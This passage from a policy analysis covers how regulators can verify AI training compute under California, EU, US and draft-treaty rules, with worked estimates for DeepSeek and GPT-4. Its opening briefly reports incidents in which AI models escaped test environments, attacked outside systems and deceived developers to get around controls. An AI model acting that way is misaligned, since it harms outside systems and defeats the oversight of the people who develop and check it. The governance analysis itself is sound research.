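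At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was referring to the kind of incident, and the published accounts do not mention any dispute over how much compute OpenAI's models had used. LawAI explains that three of the four categories of critical safety incident did not apply because they require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and LawAI found it far from clear that the incident qualified. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thought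 it had been a mistake to choose the narrower law over SB 1047.

Broader incident categories would not require developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26, because the duty to report applies only to frontier models. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving other foundation models but does not require it. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models days after OpenAI did. If the models involved were among those that McCandlish placed below the threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report the incidents to California even if people had died.

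### What California proposed in November 2026

On 18 November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations by its Government Operations Agency and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems as the reason for them. The recommendations include state safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and limits on using AI to develop more powerful AI. CalMatters reports that companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

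It is less clear which companies these rules would cover. The governor's office refers to standards for all AI companies, while the podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes standards for every large frontier company. Neither account mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold, and CalMatters does not either.

The report's plan for verification is much stronger than anything in SB 53. State-licensed evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their unredacted findings. Companies would have to prove that they were complying, and a court could bar a company that failed to do so from developing further models until it did. This is a high default, but as Wiblin describes it, it applies to companies already subject to the rules. Unless legislators also required developers to prove that they were not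 covered, a developer could still avoid the evaluators by saying that it had no model above the threshold.

Evaluators would also need to be independent of the companies they examine. At a state senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The report suggests the state could assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them.

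Another recommendation would require companies to report to the state every quarter how they divided their computing power, including how much they used for AI systems that do AI research. If the reports included totals, the state would know the most compute each company could have used for training that quarter. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, a company with 10,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so it could not have trained a frontier model in that quarter alone. A company with 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26, and could have trained three frontier models or none, depending on how it divided the work. The largest developers would therefore have to report each training run separately for the state to know how many they had trained. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to avoid a cap on AI research unless the law defines "AI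 research" carefully.

None of this is law. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin notes that the Legislature could act faster with a two-thirds majority or in a special session.

### Audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois will begin requiring audits of large developers in the same month, January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Transformer contrasts this with a federal draft bill under which auditors would also judge whether a company's measures were adequate.

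An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Two California laws from 2026 set standards for AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Townsend reasoned that a regulator should check those who claim the lighter duties. The Illinois audits will instead examine companies that already accept the stricter ones, and a company that counts all its models as below 10^26 will not have an auditor. The audits could still catch an undercount at a company that has acknowledged at least one frontier model. To establish whether the company applied its framework to every frontier model, an auditor would have to know which models those were, and could ask for the training records of the company's other models. An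 auditor that accepted the company's own list would miss any model wrongly left off it.

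## Estimating compute from outside: DeepSeek and models with undisclosed figures

A regulator without access to a developer's records can still estimate a model's training compute from public evidence. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test of the limits of such estimates. DeepSeek published enough information to calculate the total in two ways, and its figures have been disputed ever since.

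### What DeepSeek's figures imply

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the inputs to both of the usual formulas. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Of these, 2.664 million went on pre-training, 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 on post-training. The architecture estimate for pre-training is

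6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is a third of the European threshold. The later stages would add about 5 per cent if the chips worked at the same speed.

The chip-hours give a ceiling. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. The European Commission puts the H100's 16-bit peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s. If every chip had run at that speed for every second of training, the total would be

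2,788,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, so the true ceiling is closer to 2 × 10^25. The table applies the 20 to 60 per cent utilisation that Erben and colleagues consider typical.

| Peak speed used | Total at 20% utilisation | Total at 60% | Ceiling (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
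| 8-bit | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The chip-hours alone therefore do not prove that the model is below 10^25, because it would be above that if the chips averaged more than half their 8-bit peak. That is unlikely, since the architecture estimate implies an average of only 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, or 33 per cent of the 16-bit peak.

These estimates depend on figures DeepSeek reported. Anyone can check the parameter count because DeepSeek published the weights, but outsiders cannot check the number of training tokens or chip-hours. To reach 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it reported. At the same speed per chip, its cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about 165 days instead of 57. DeepSeek could have understated its figures by a factor of two without changing the model's tier, but the figures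 themselves do not rule out an understatement by a factor of three.

### What a comparison of estimates can catch

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates, compare them, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. To investigate further, a regulator could ask the developer to justify each estimate and disclose its inputs.

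Even the factor of two depends on sensible assumptions. An outsider acting in good faith could apply 40 per cent utilisation to either the 8-bit or the 16-bit peak. For DeepSeek-V3, the 8-bit peak gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.4 times the architecture estimate, while the 16-bit peak gives only 1.2 times that estimate.

The tenfold test is too coarse to decide most cases near a threshold. Suppose training a model took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider reports the chip-hours accurately but understates the tokens, so that the architecture estimate comes to 5 × 10^24. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the European threshold but differ by only a factor of five.

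A developer could understate its compute and keep its figures consistent by reducing tokens and chip-hours in the same proportion. If it had used 45 trillion tokens and 8.1 million chip-hours, it could divide both by three and report figures that looked just like DeepSeek-V3's, with the same plausible utilisation. There is no evidence that DeepSeek did this. DeepSeek also reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which matches its total of 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. This agreement makes a careless mistake less likely, but a developer falsifying its figures could easily make them agree.

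A regulator can make it harder to lie about compute by also using evidence from other sources. Erben and colleagues suggest working out the chip-hours from the energy used in training, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. DeepSeek-V3 would probably have qualified for such an investigation, since in DeepSeek's own tests it performed about as well as leading closed models. But a model can also perform unusually well for its compute because of more efficient methods, better data, or distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers.

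### What the 5.6 million dollars left out

The public argument about DeepSeek-V3 has been mostly about its cost. DeepSeek calculated a figure of $5.576 million by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This figure became famous as the price of a frontier model, although DeepSeek stated that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

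In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called the figure "misleading" in a joint advisory, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*. They objected that it excluded the cost of data DeepSeek had obtained through malicious distillation, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports.

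Most of what the figure left out was cost that the EU would not count as training compute anyway.

| Item | In the 5.576 million dollars? | In the EU's compute total? |
|---|---|---|
| Official training run | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier research and failed experiments | No | No, if only people learned from them |
| Salaries | No | No |
| Generating data with DeepSeek's own R1 models | Unclear | Yes, unless the data are public |
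| Generating answers with other companies' models | No, according to the US agencies | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Training the models that gave the answers | No | No |

Even if DeepSeek-V3 cost far more than 5.6 million dollars, as a critic might argue, that would therefore not cast doubt on the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the generated data could raise the EU total. DeepSeek reports that it distilled reasoning skills into V3 from a model in its R1 series. If that model had as many active parameters as V3, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, six times as much text as DeepSeek used for pre-training.

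### Whether the distillation allegations change the count

Allegations against Chinese developers grew during 2026. In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted at the time that DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI and Anthropic had named. The September advisory accused DeepSeek and five other companies, and listed the models each had targeted.

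*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. DeepSeek did not comment. DeepSeek (2026) says in its documentation for V4, its next major model, that the pre-training data was public or licensed and that the question-and-answer pairs used later came from its own research team. The Decoder found no confirmation in the V4 report that DeepSeek had distilled from GPT or Claude.

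SecureWorld's summary of the advisory describes a campaign since late 2024 that fed the training of R1 and V3. Most of the targets it lists, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out in 2025, too late to contribute to the V3 of December 2024, although they could have contributed to later versions. The list also includes several variants of GPT-4, some of which were available in time.

Even if every allegation is true, the effect on the EU's count is small. The agencies describe billions of tokens. If DeepSeek had obtained 100 billion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters, which is a generous assumption on both counts, generating them would have taken

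2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 2 per cent of the threshold. The far larger amount of compute that trained the American model does not count under the Commission's rule on distillation.

The allegations make a low total easier to believe. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies concluded that distillation had reduced the companies' compute costs. If a regulator proved the whole case against DeepSeek, that would explain how V3 performed so well with so little compute, but it would not give the regulator better grounds for presuming systemic risk.

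### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3 per cent below the threshold

The problem is much harder near the threshold, as DeepSeek's newer models show. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro. These figures give an architecture-based estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 3 × 10^23 FLOP from any source would take the model past the 10^25 threshold.

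One possible source is the arithmetic that the simple formula leaves out. For Llama 3.1 405B, the detailed calculation gave a figure about 7 per cent higher than the formula did, and the same increase would put V4-Pro at 1.04 × 10^25. The increase may be smaller for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek redesigned the model to use less compute on long texts.

It is also unclear how much of the post-training compute counts. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into V4-Pro. If the experts count as parent models, DeepSeek can leave out the compute that trained them under the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines' general rule is that providers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The distillation counts in either case because it updates V4-Pro's parameters, and about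 a trillion tokens of it would be enough to pass the threshold.

DeepSeek's documentation for V4 gives the number of parameters but no training compute, token count or chip-hours. An outsider's estimate based on the technical report can fall within a few per cent of the threshold, too close to show which tier the model belongs in. For the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far enough below the threshold that the uncertainty doesn't affect its tier.

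### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed models

Many developers publish much less than DeepSeek. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. The best-known public estimates of other developers' training compute come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose database covers more than 3,200 AI systems.

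Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the methods. If a developer reports its total, Epoch AI uses that. If not, it prefers to count operations from the model's architecture and data, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. (Erben and colleagues prefer hardware estimates for regulators, partly because developers have to reveal less about their methods.) When it has too little information for either, it can work backwards from test scores:

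1. It collects the scores of many models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. It reads off the compute that would match the undisclosed model's scores, and checks that the answer holds up when it leaves some scores out.
4. It combines the result with anything known about the developer's chips.

Estimates based on test scores can be wrong because developers differ in efficiency. Suppose known models score 70 per cent on a test after 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a new model gets the same score. If its developer's methods are three times as efficient, the model used only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and is below the European threshold. Epoch AI can reduce this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but the efficiency of a secretive developer is difficult to judge. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less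 than 10^26 FLOP suggests that strong results do not always require record amounts of compute.

Outside estimators may have little evidence to work with, as with OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI bases its estimate on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Erben and colleagues cite a report of about 25,000 A100 chips. If training lasted two to four months, which they consider usual for leading models, and utilisation was 20 to 60 per cent, the total was between 8.1 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

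| Model | Public evidence | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Parameters, tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters, tokens, chip-hours | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below, if the inputs are true |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Parameters, tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Too close to tell |
| GPT-4 | Reported number of chips | 8.1 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25 | Probably above |
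| Llama 3.1 405B | Parameters, tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |

Nobody knows how many other models are above the thresholds. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to project the number above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also uses Epoch AI's data to forecast the numbers above 10^25 and 10^26 up to 2028. Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 by 2030. It warns that such projections probably become too low as frontier models move further above a threshold, because models with less compute are less likely to be notable enough for its database or to have public documentation. A regulator that relied on the database would therefore tend to miss the developers that attract the least attention.

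### Assigning a tier on the regulator's estimate

Erben and colleagues think the EU's enforcers could, on their own initiative, classify a model as posing systemic risk if they suspect its provider has broken the reporting rules. Whether an outside estimate would be enough depends on how sure the enforcers have to be, which neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify.

Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence grade, and each grade has a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The table shows what the grades would mean for a regulator, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

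| Grade | 90 per cent range | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 is above 10^25 | Estimate needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | 85% | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | 69% | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | 63% | 3.1 × 10^26 |

An estimate of 2 × 10^25 is enough at every grade if the regulator only has to show that the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold, but it is not enough at any grade if the regulator has to be 95 per cent sure.

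A demanding standard of proof rewards developers for withholding information. Suppose a model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and outsiders estimate this correctly. If the developer publishes its inputs, the estimate is graded Confident and the regulator can be 95 per cent sure that the model belongs in the stricter tier. If the developer publishes nothing, the estimate is graded Speculative and would have to be six times higher for the regulator to be as sure.

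A "more likely than not" standard removes that reward but creates a smaller one. Developers will offer evidence to correct overestimates of their compute but keep quiet about underestimates. Over time, most of the remaining mistakes will be models placed in too light a tier.

The regulator could instead use the top of the range whenever a developer withholds its inputs. A Speculative estimate of 10^24 would then count as 3.1 × 10^25, giving the developer a strong reason to supply better figures. This high default would also put any undisclosed model with a Speculative estimate above about 3.2 × 10^23 in the stricter tier, including many that are far below the threshold but whose developers have poor records.

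A more moderate rule would let the regulator demand the inputs when an estimate exceeds the threshold, and use the estimate to set the tier only if the developer refused or had no records. The Commission can already demand the inputs, but no rule makes its own estimate binding if the developer doesn't provide them.

A fair procedure would also show the developer how the regulator arrived at its number. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies the right to be heard before a decision against them and the right to see their file. The developer needs to be able to correct the estimate before the decision, with protection for any trade secrets in the logs. This timing matters more for compute than for capability. A provider whose model the Commission has designated for its capabilities can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, for example that other models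 have overtaken its own. A provider designated for failing to notify has no such option under the guidelines, and the compute used in a finished training run does not change.

Compute estimates based on test scores are the least suitable basis for a decision. The Commission would infer high compute from a model's abilities, then presume high abilities from the compute. Epoch AI avoids the same circular reasoning by advising researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how compute affects test scores. If the scores are good enough evidence, the Commission can designate the model on its capabilities directly. It would need the compute figure only to show that the provider should have notified it earlier, and an estimate from test scores is weak evidence of that.

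## Counting hardware instead of training runs: US reporting rules and treaty proposals

A regulator that cannot count the operations in a training run may still be able to count the chips that could have performed them. Chips have serial numbers, someone has to buy them and pay for their electricity, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. From 2023 to January 2025, the United States had one reporting threshold for models and another for clusters, which are groups of chips networked to work on the same task. Several proposed treaties go further and place most of the duties on whoever holds the chips.

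### The American reporting scheme

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies that were developing very capable general models, or had shown that they intended to, had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained nothing on it.

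The order left the department to define which models and clusters were large enough to be reported. Until it did, the thresholds were 10^26 operations for a model (10^23 if its training data was mainly biological sequences) and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order gave no substitute value for companies that did not know their model's training compute.

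On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the proposed thresholds, which were the same as the order's except that a cluster's network had to run at 300 gigabits per second or faster. Companies would have had to report an older cluster with 200-gigabit links under the order but not under the proposed rule.

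A company that had filed one report but no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. This would have made a company's silence easier for BIS to interpret, because a company that stopped filing too early would have been in breach, and one that hid a new training run would have had to make a false statement. In the EU, by contrast, a provider below the threshold files nothing. The American rule would have had this effect only on companies that had already reported, so a developer that had never reported, and that BIS had not identified, could still have stayed silent.

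BIS also had stronger verification powers than California's Attorney General has now. It acted under the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. BIS never used these powers to enforce the new rule, which was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order two months later, so the survey was the main data collection under the scheme. A later order, Executive Order 14409, deals mostly with security and directs agencies to assess how advanced models could be used in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

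### Why capacity gives only an upper bound

The two American thresholds are closely related. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 / (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Such a cluster has 100,000 of the chips from the earlier examples, which each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The order did not specify a number format, so an owner that counted the chips' faster 8-bit speed would have reached the threshold with about 50,000.

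| Peak speed of the cluster (FLOP/s) | Number of chips | Time to reach 10^26 at 40% utilisation | Most operations possible in a year, at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 289 days | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 29 days | 3.2 × 10^27 |

The last column shows that a small developer with 3,000 of these chips and no access to anyone else's cannot perform 10^26 operations in a year, even at full speed. A list of its chips would be enough to prove that it had not done so.

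A large developer's training runs are much harder to infer from its capacity, because it also uses its chips to answer customers' requests and run experiments. The company with 100,000 chips in the California example could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, but it would file the same cluster report whether it had trained three frontier models or none.

A stricter rule, which the American scheme did not have, could count any capacity the company can't account for as part of its largest training run. Suppose the company reports 7 × 10^25 operations for that run and has records of another 2 × 10^26 for other work. That leaves 4 × 10^25 unexplained, which would raise the model's total to 1.1 × 10^26 and put it in the stricter tier. The company would have a reason to keep records of all its computing. But the result depends heavily on utilisation. At 35 per cent instead of 40, the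 cluster performs only 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, leaving almost nothing to explain.

### What a cloud company's records can confirm

Executive Order 14110 also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign, but not American, customers that trained large models on their chips. Until the department set its own definition, a model counted as large if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. The companies had to identify the customer and report that the training run existed, but not how much compute it used.

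Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to verify their customers' identities and record each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to report large training runs to the American company, which would have had to stop supplying any reseller that failed to report them. The penalty for a missing report would therefore have fallen on the company that could have provided it, as Ayres and Gertner recommend.

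*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats identity checks, workload classification and compute accounting as separate tasks for a cloud company. Much of the data for compute accounting already exists. Ansari notes that cloud companies record the type of chip, the chip-hours, the network layout and the power draw for their own purposes, and rates these records as usable now. One of the example chips can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a customer billed for 27 million chip-hours must have performed fewer than 10^26 operations on the rented chips. A customer billed for 80 million could have performed anywhere from 5.8 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26, at utilisations of 20 to 60 per cent. To establish whether the total reached 10^26, the cloud company would have to supply measurements of how busy the chips were.

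Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. The companies would not need to see the customer's code or data, but each would still see only the part of the customer's work that it hosts.

Software can also classify workloads from signs such as power use and network traffic, and in tests across ten model designs it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If training is rare, however, many of the jobs it flags may be something else. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are AI training, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind. It would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others. A correct label also does not show which model is being trained.

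This evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as with Google. An ordinary cloud bill has to match what the customer paid, but chip-hours used within one firm are recorded as an internal allocation, with no outside payment to compare them with.

The firm's chip supplier and electricity company are still independent sources of evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 of them would use about 70 gigawatt-hours in 29 days. The electricity bill could confirm that the cluster was busy but, as Ansari points out, not whether it was training AI or running climate simulations or financial models, so it too gives only an upper bound on training compute.

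Hardware reporting rules are also limited by location. A European reporting duty on data-centre operators would directly cover only the data centres in Europe, about a quarter of the total. The American order covered some activity abroad through resellers, but not a foreign developer using its own chips in its own country. Because a provider's duties in the EU do not depend on where the training took place, the EU could instead require the provider to obtain signed records from its cloud company. The provider would bear the consequences if the cloud company refused, so it would have a reason to agree on the records in the contract before training started.

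### Treaty proposals that put the duty on chips

No treaty limits training compute yet. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements that would rely on controlling AI hardware. Four set compute thresholds, and the other four focus on verification and do not specify thresholds.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people because it expects such AI to cause human extinction. The other three proposals with thresholds are Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and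 colleagues. (Koopmanschap therefore helped to write one of the proposals he later compared.)

| Proposal | Training that needs a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Banned training (FLOP) | Processing speed that needs a licence or monitoring (FLOP/s) | Banned speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10^25 | None | None |
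| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^17 | 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^18 | 10^20 |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. These four proposals all begin to restrict training at 10^25 FLOP or less, which is below the thresholds in the American laws. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold below the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

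The speed thresholds determine how much attention owners with little hardware receive. At 40 per cent utilisation, hardware at the lower speed threshold in *A Narrow Path* would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with 289 days in Aguirre's proposal. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, where their ban begins. They consider this slow enough to leave such owners alone. Under a hardware threshold, regulators thus presume that everyone below it uses little training compute, and they base this on the hardware's physical limits instead of the owner's word.

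The proposals also differ on who reports. In Aguirre's, custodians of the hardware report their computation to a national and an international agency, and later the hardware sends reports directly to the international agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies less on reports and, according to Ansari, proposes tamper-proof limits that would automatically stop a chip after a set number of operations.

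### What happens to hardware nobody can account for

Scher and colleagues' draft is the most detailed. It would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body to run inspections. Each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register the chips within 120 days, then update the registration at least every 90 days.

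| What is missing or in doubt | What follows under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access to the data for a planned run above 10^22 FLOP | The technical body can refuse permission to train |
| Proof of what a declared cluster is doing | The owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off |
| Proof that a broken or surplus chip no longer works | The chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction |
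| A way to track the chips a factory makes | The factory must stop making AI chips |
| An explanation for a suspected secret site | Inspectors can enter within 24 hours, if the Executive Council agrees |
| Permission for a run above the limits | The country must stop the run and report it |

Most of these are high defaults, and they are much harsher than those in existing laws. A European provider that loses an argument about its tier has to assess risks and report incidents, whereas under the draft, an owner that can't prove what its chips are doing loses the use of them. At a rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost 4.8 million dollars a day, so an owner would pay a great deal for proof if it were possible. Scher and colleagues think that with current technology, proof would probably require permanent on-site inspectors.

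The defaults are weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Executive Council has to approve an inspection of a suspected site by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, which would include switching off a cluster. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and leaving them free to investigate with their own intelligence services.

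Under the draft's one explicit presumption, the other countries may assume that unauthorised AI development exceeding the training limits was aimed at creating superintelligence. The draft allows countries to use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against activities with that aim, and the presumption means they would not have to prove intent. The draft sets out no way to rebut the presumption, although a country accused of a breach has five days to provide an explanation.

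As with the EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP, somebody must first establish that the training exceeded the limit. A country that cannot account for its chips may have broken its duty to register them, but other countries would still need credible evidence of what the chips were for. That seems right, given how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The draft does settle one common counting question against the developer. When operations use an unusual number format, the total is the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

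Presuming a breach from untraced chips alone would also be unworkable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. If the other 4.5 million were all like the example chips and worked together at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 hours. Regulators who assumed the worst about all untraced chips would therefore have to presume a breach every day, although nobody thinks the chips form one cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, and conclude that large facilities are much easier to detect than small ones.

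### Compute records signed by the chips

A signed record from each chip would reduce the need to trust the developer or the cloud company. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss chips that could report how much compute a training run used without revealing the model. Combined with the methods Ansari reviews, such a system could work in four steps:

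1. A protected counter on each chip records the operations the chip performs.
2. The chip signs the count with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, so that nobody can alter the number without invalidating the signature.
3. The regulator checks the signatures and adds up the counts.
4. To connect the total to a particular model, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector reruns a few of the stretches between copies and checks that the results match.

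Without the fourth step, a signed count, like an electricity bill, proves that the chips were used but not for which model.

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary parts, since it contains secret keys and can sign statements about the software it is running. But in April 2026, Ansari rated both secure counters and proof of training as still needing research and development. The H100's protections did not yet work across many chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands. O'Gara and colleagues list physical tampering, leaks of trade secrets, differences between chip designs, cost and long lead times as open problems. By the estimate Ansari cites for developing the meters and replacing old chips, a programme begun in April 2026 would produce enough secure meters between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips sooner, in one to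 two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

Signed counts would allow a milder fallback rule than switching the cluster off. If a chip's record were missing, the regulator could assume the chip had run at peak speed the whole time. The earlier run, with 8,000 chips for 40 days, came to 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP. If 160 chips had no record, the total would rise to 1.14 × 10^25, or 3 per cent more. If no chip had a record, it would rise to 2.8 × 10^25. A few broken counters would add little to the developer's total, but the developer would have a strong reason to keep most of them working.

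A more drastic design, called offline licensing, builds the high default into the chip. The chip needs regular permission to keep running, and in one version it drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the permission expires. A developer that stopped reporting would soon have no useful chips. Ansari expects many countries to reject any system that lets another government disable their hardware remotely.

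Chip makers would first have to design and pay for the meters. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers might benefit, because governments that could verify how buyers used chips might let the companies sell to more countries.

### Small and older clusters

Inspection costs much more per chip at a small site. If a permanent inspection team costs $2 million a year, that is $20 per chip in a cluster of 100,000 but $20,000 per chip in a cluster of 100. Scher and colleagues would therefore move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into shared facilities. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, which the draft's commentary compares to ordinary cloud computing. A university that had built its own machine room would lose most of the benefit. Governments could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips outright. They could also pay a lower price for broken chips, to give owners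 a reason to hand them in.

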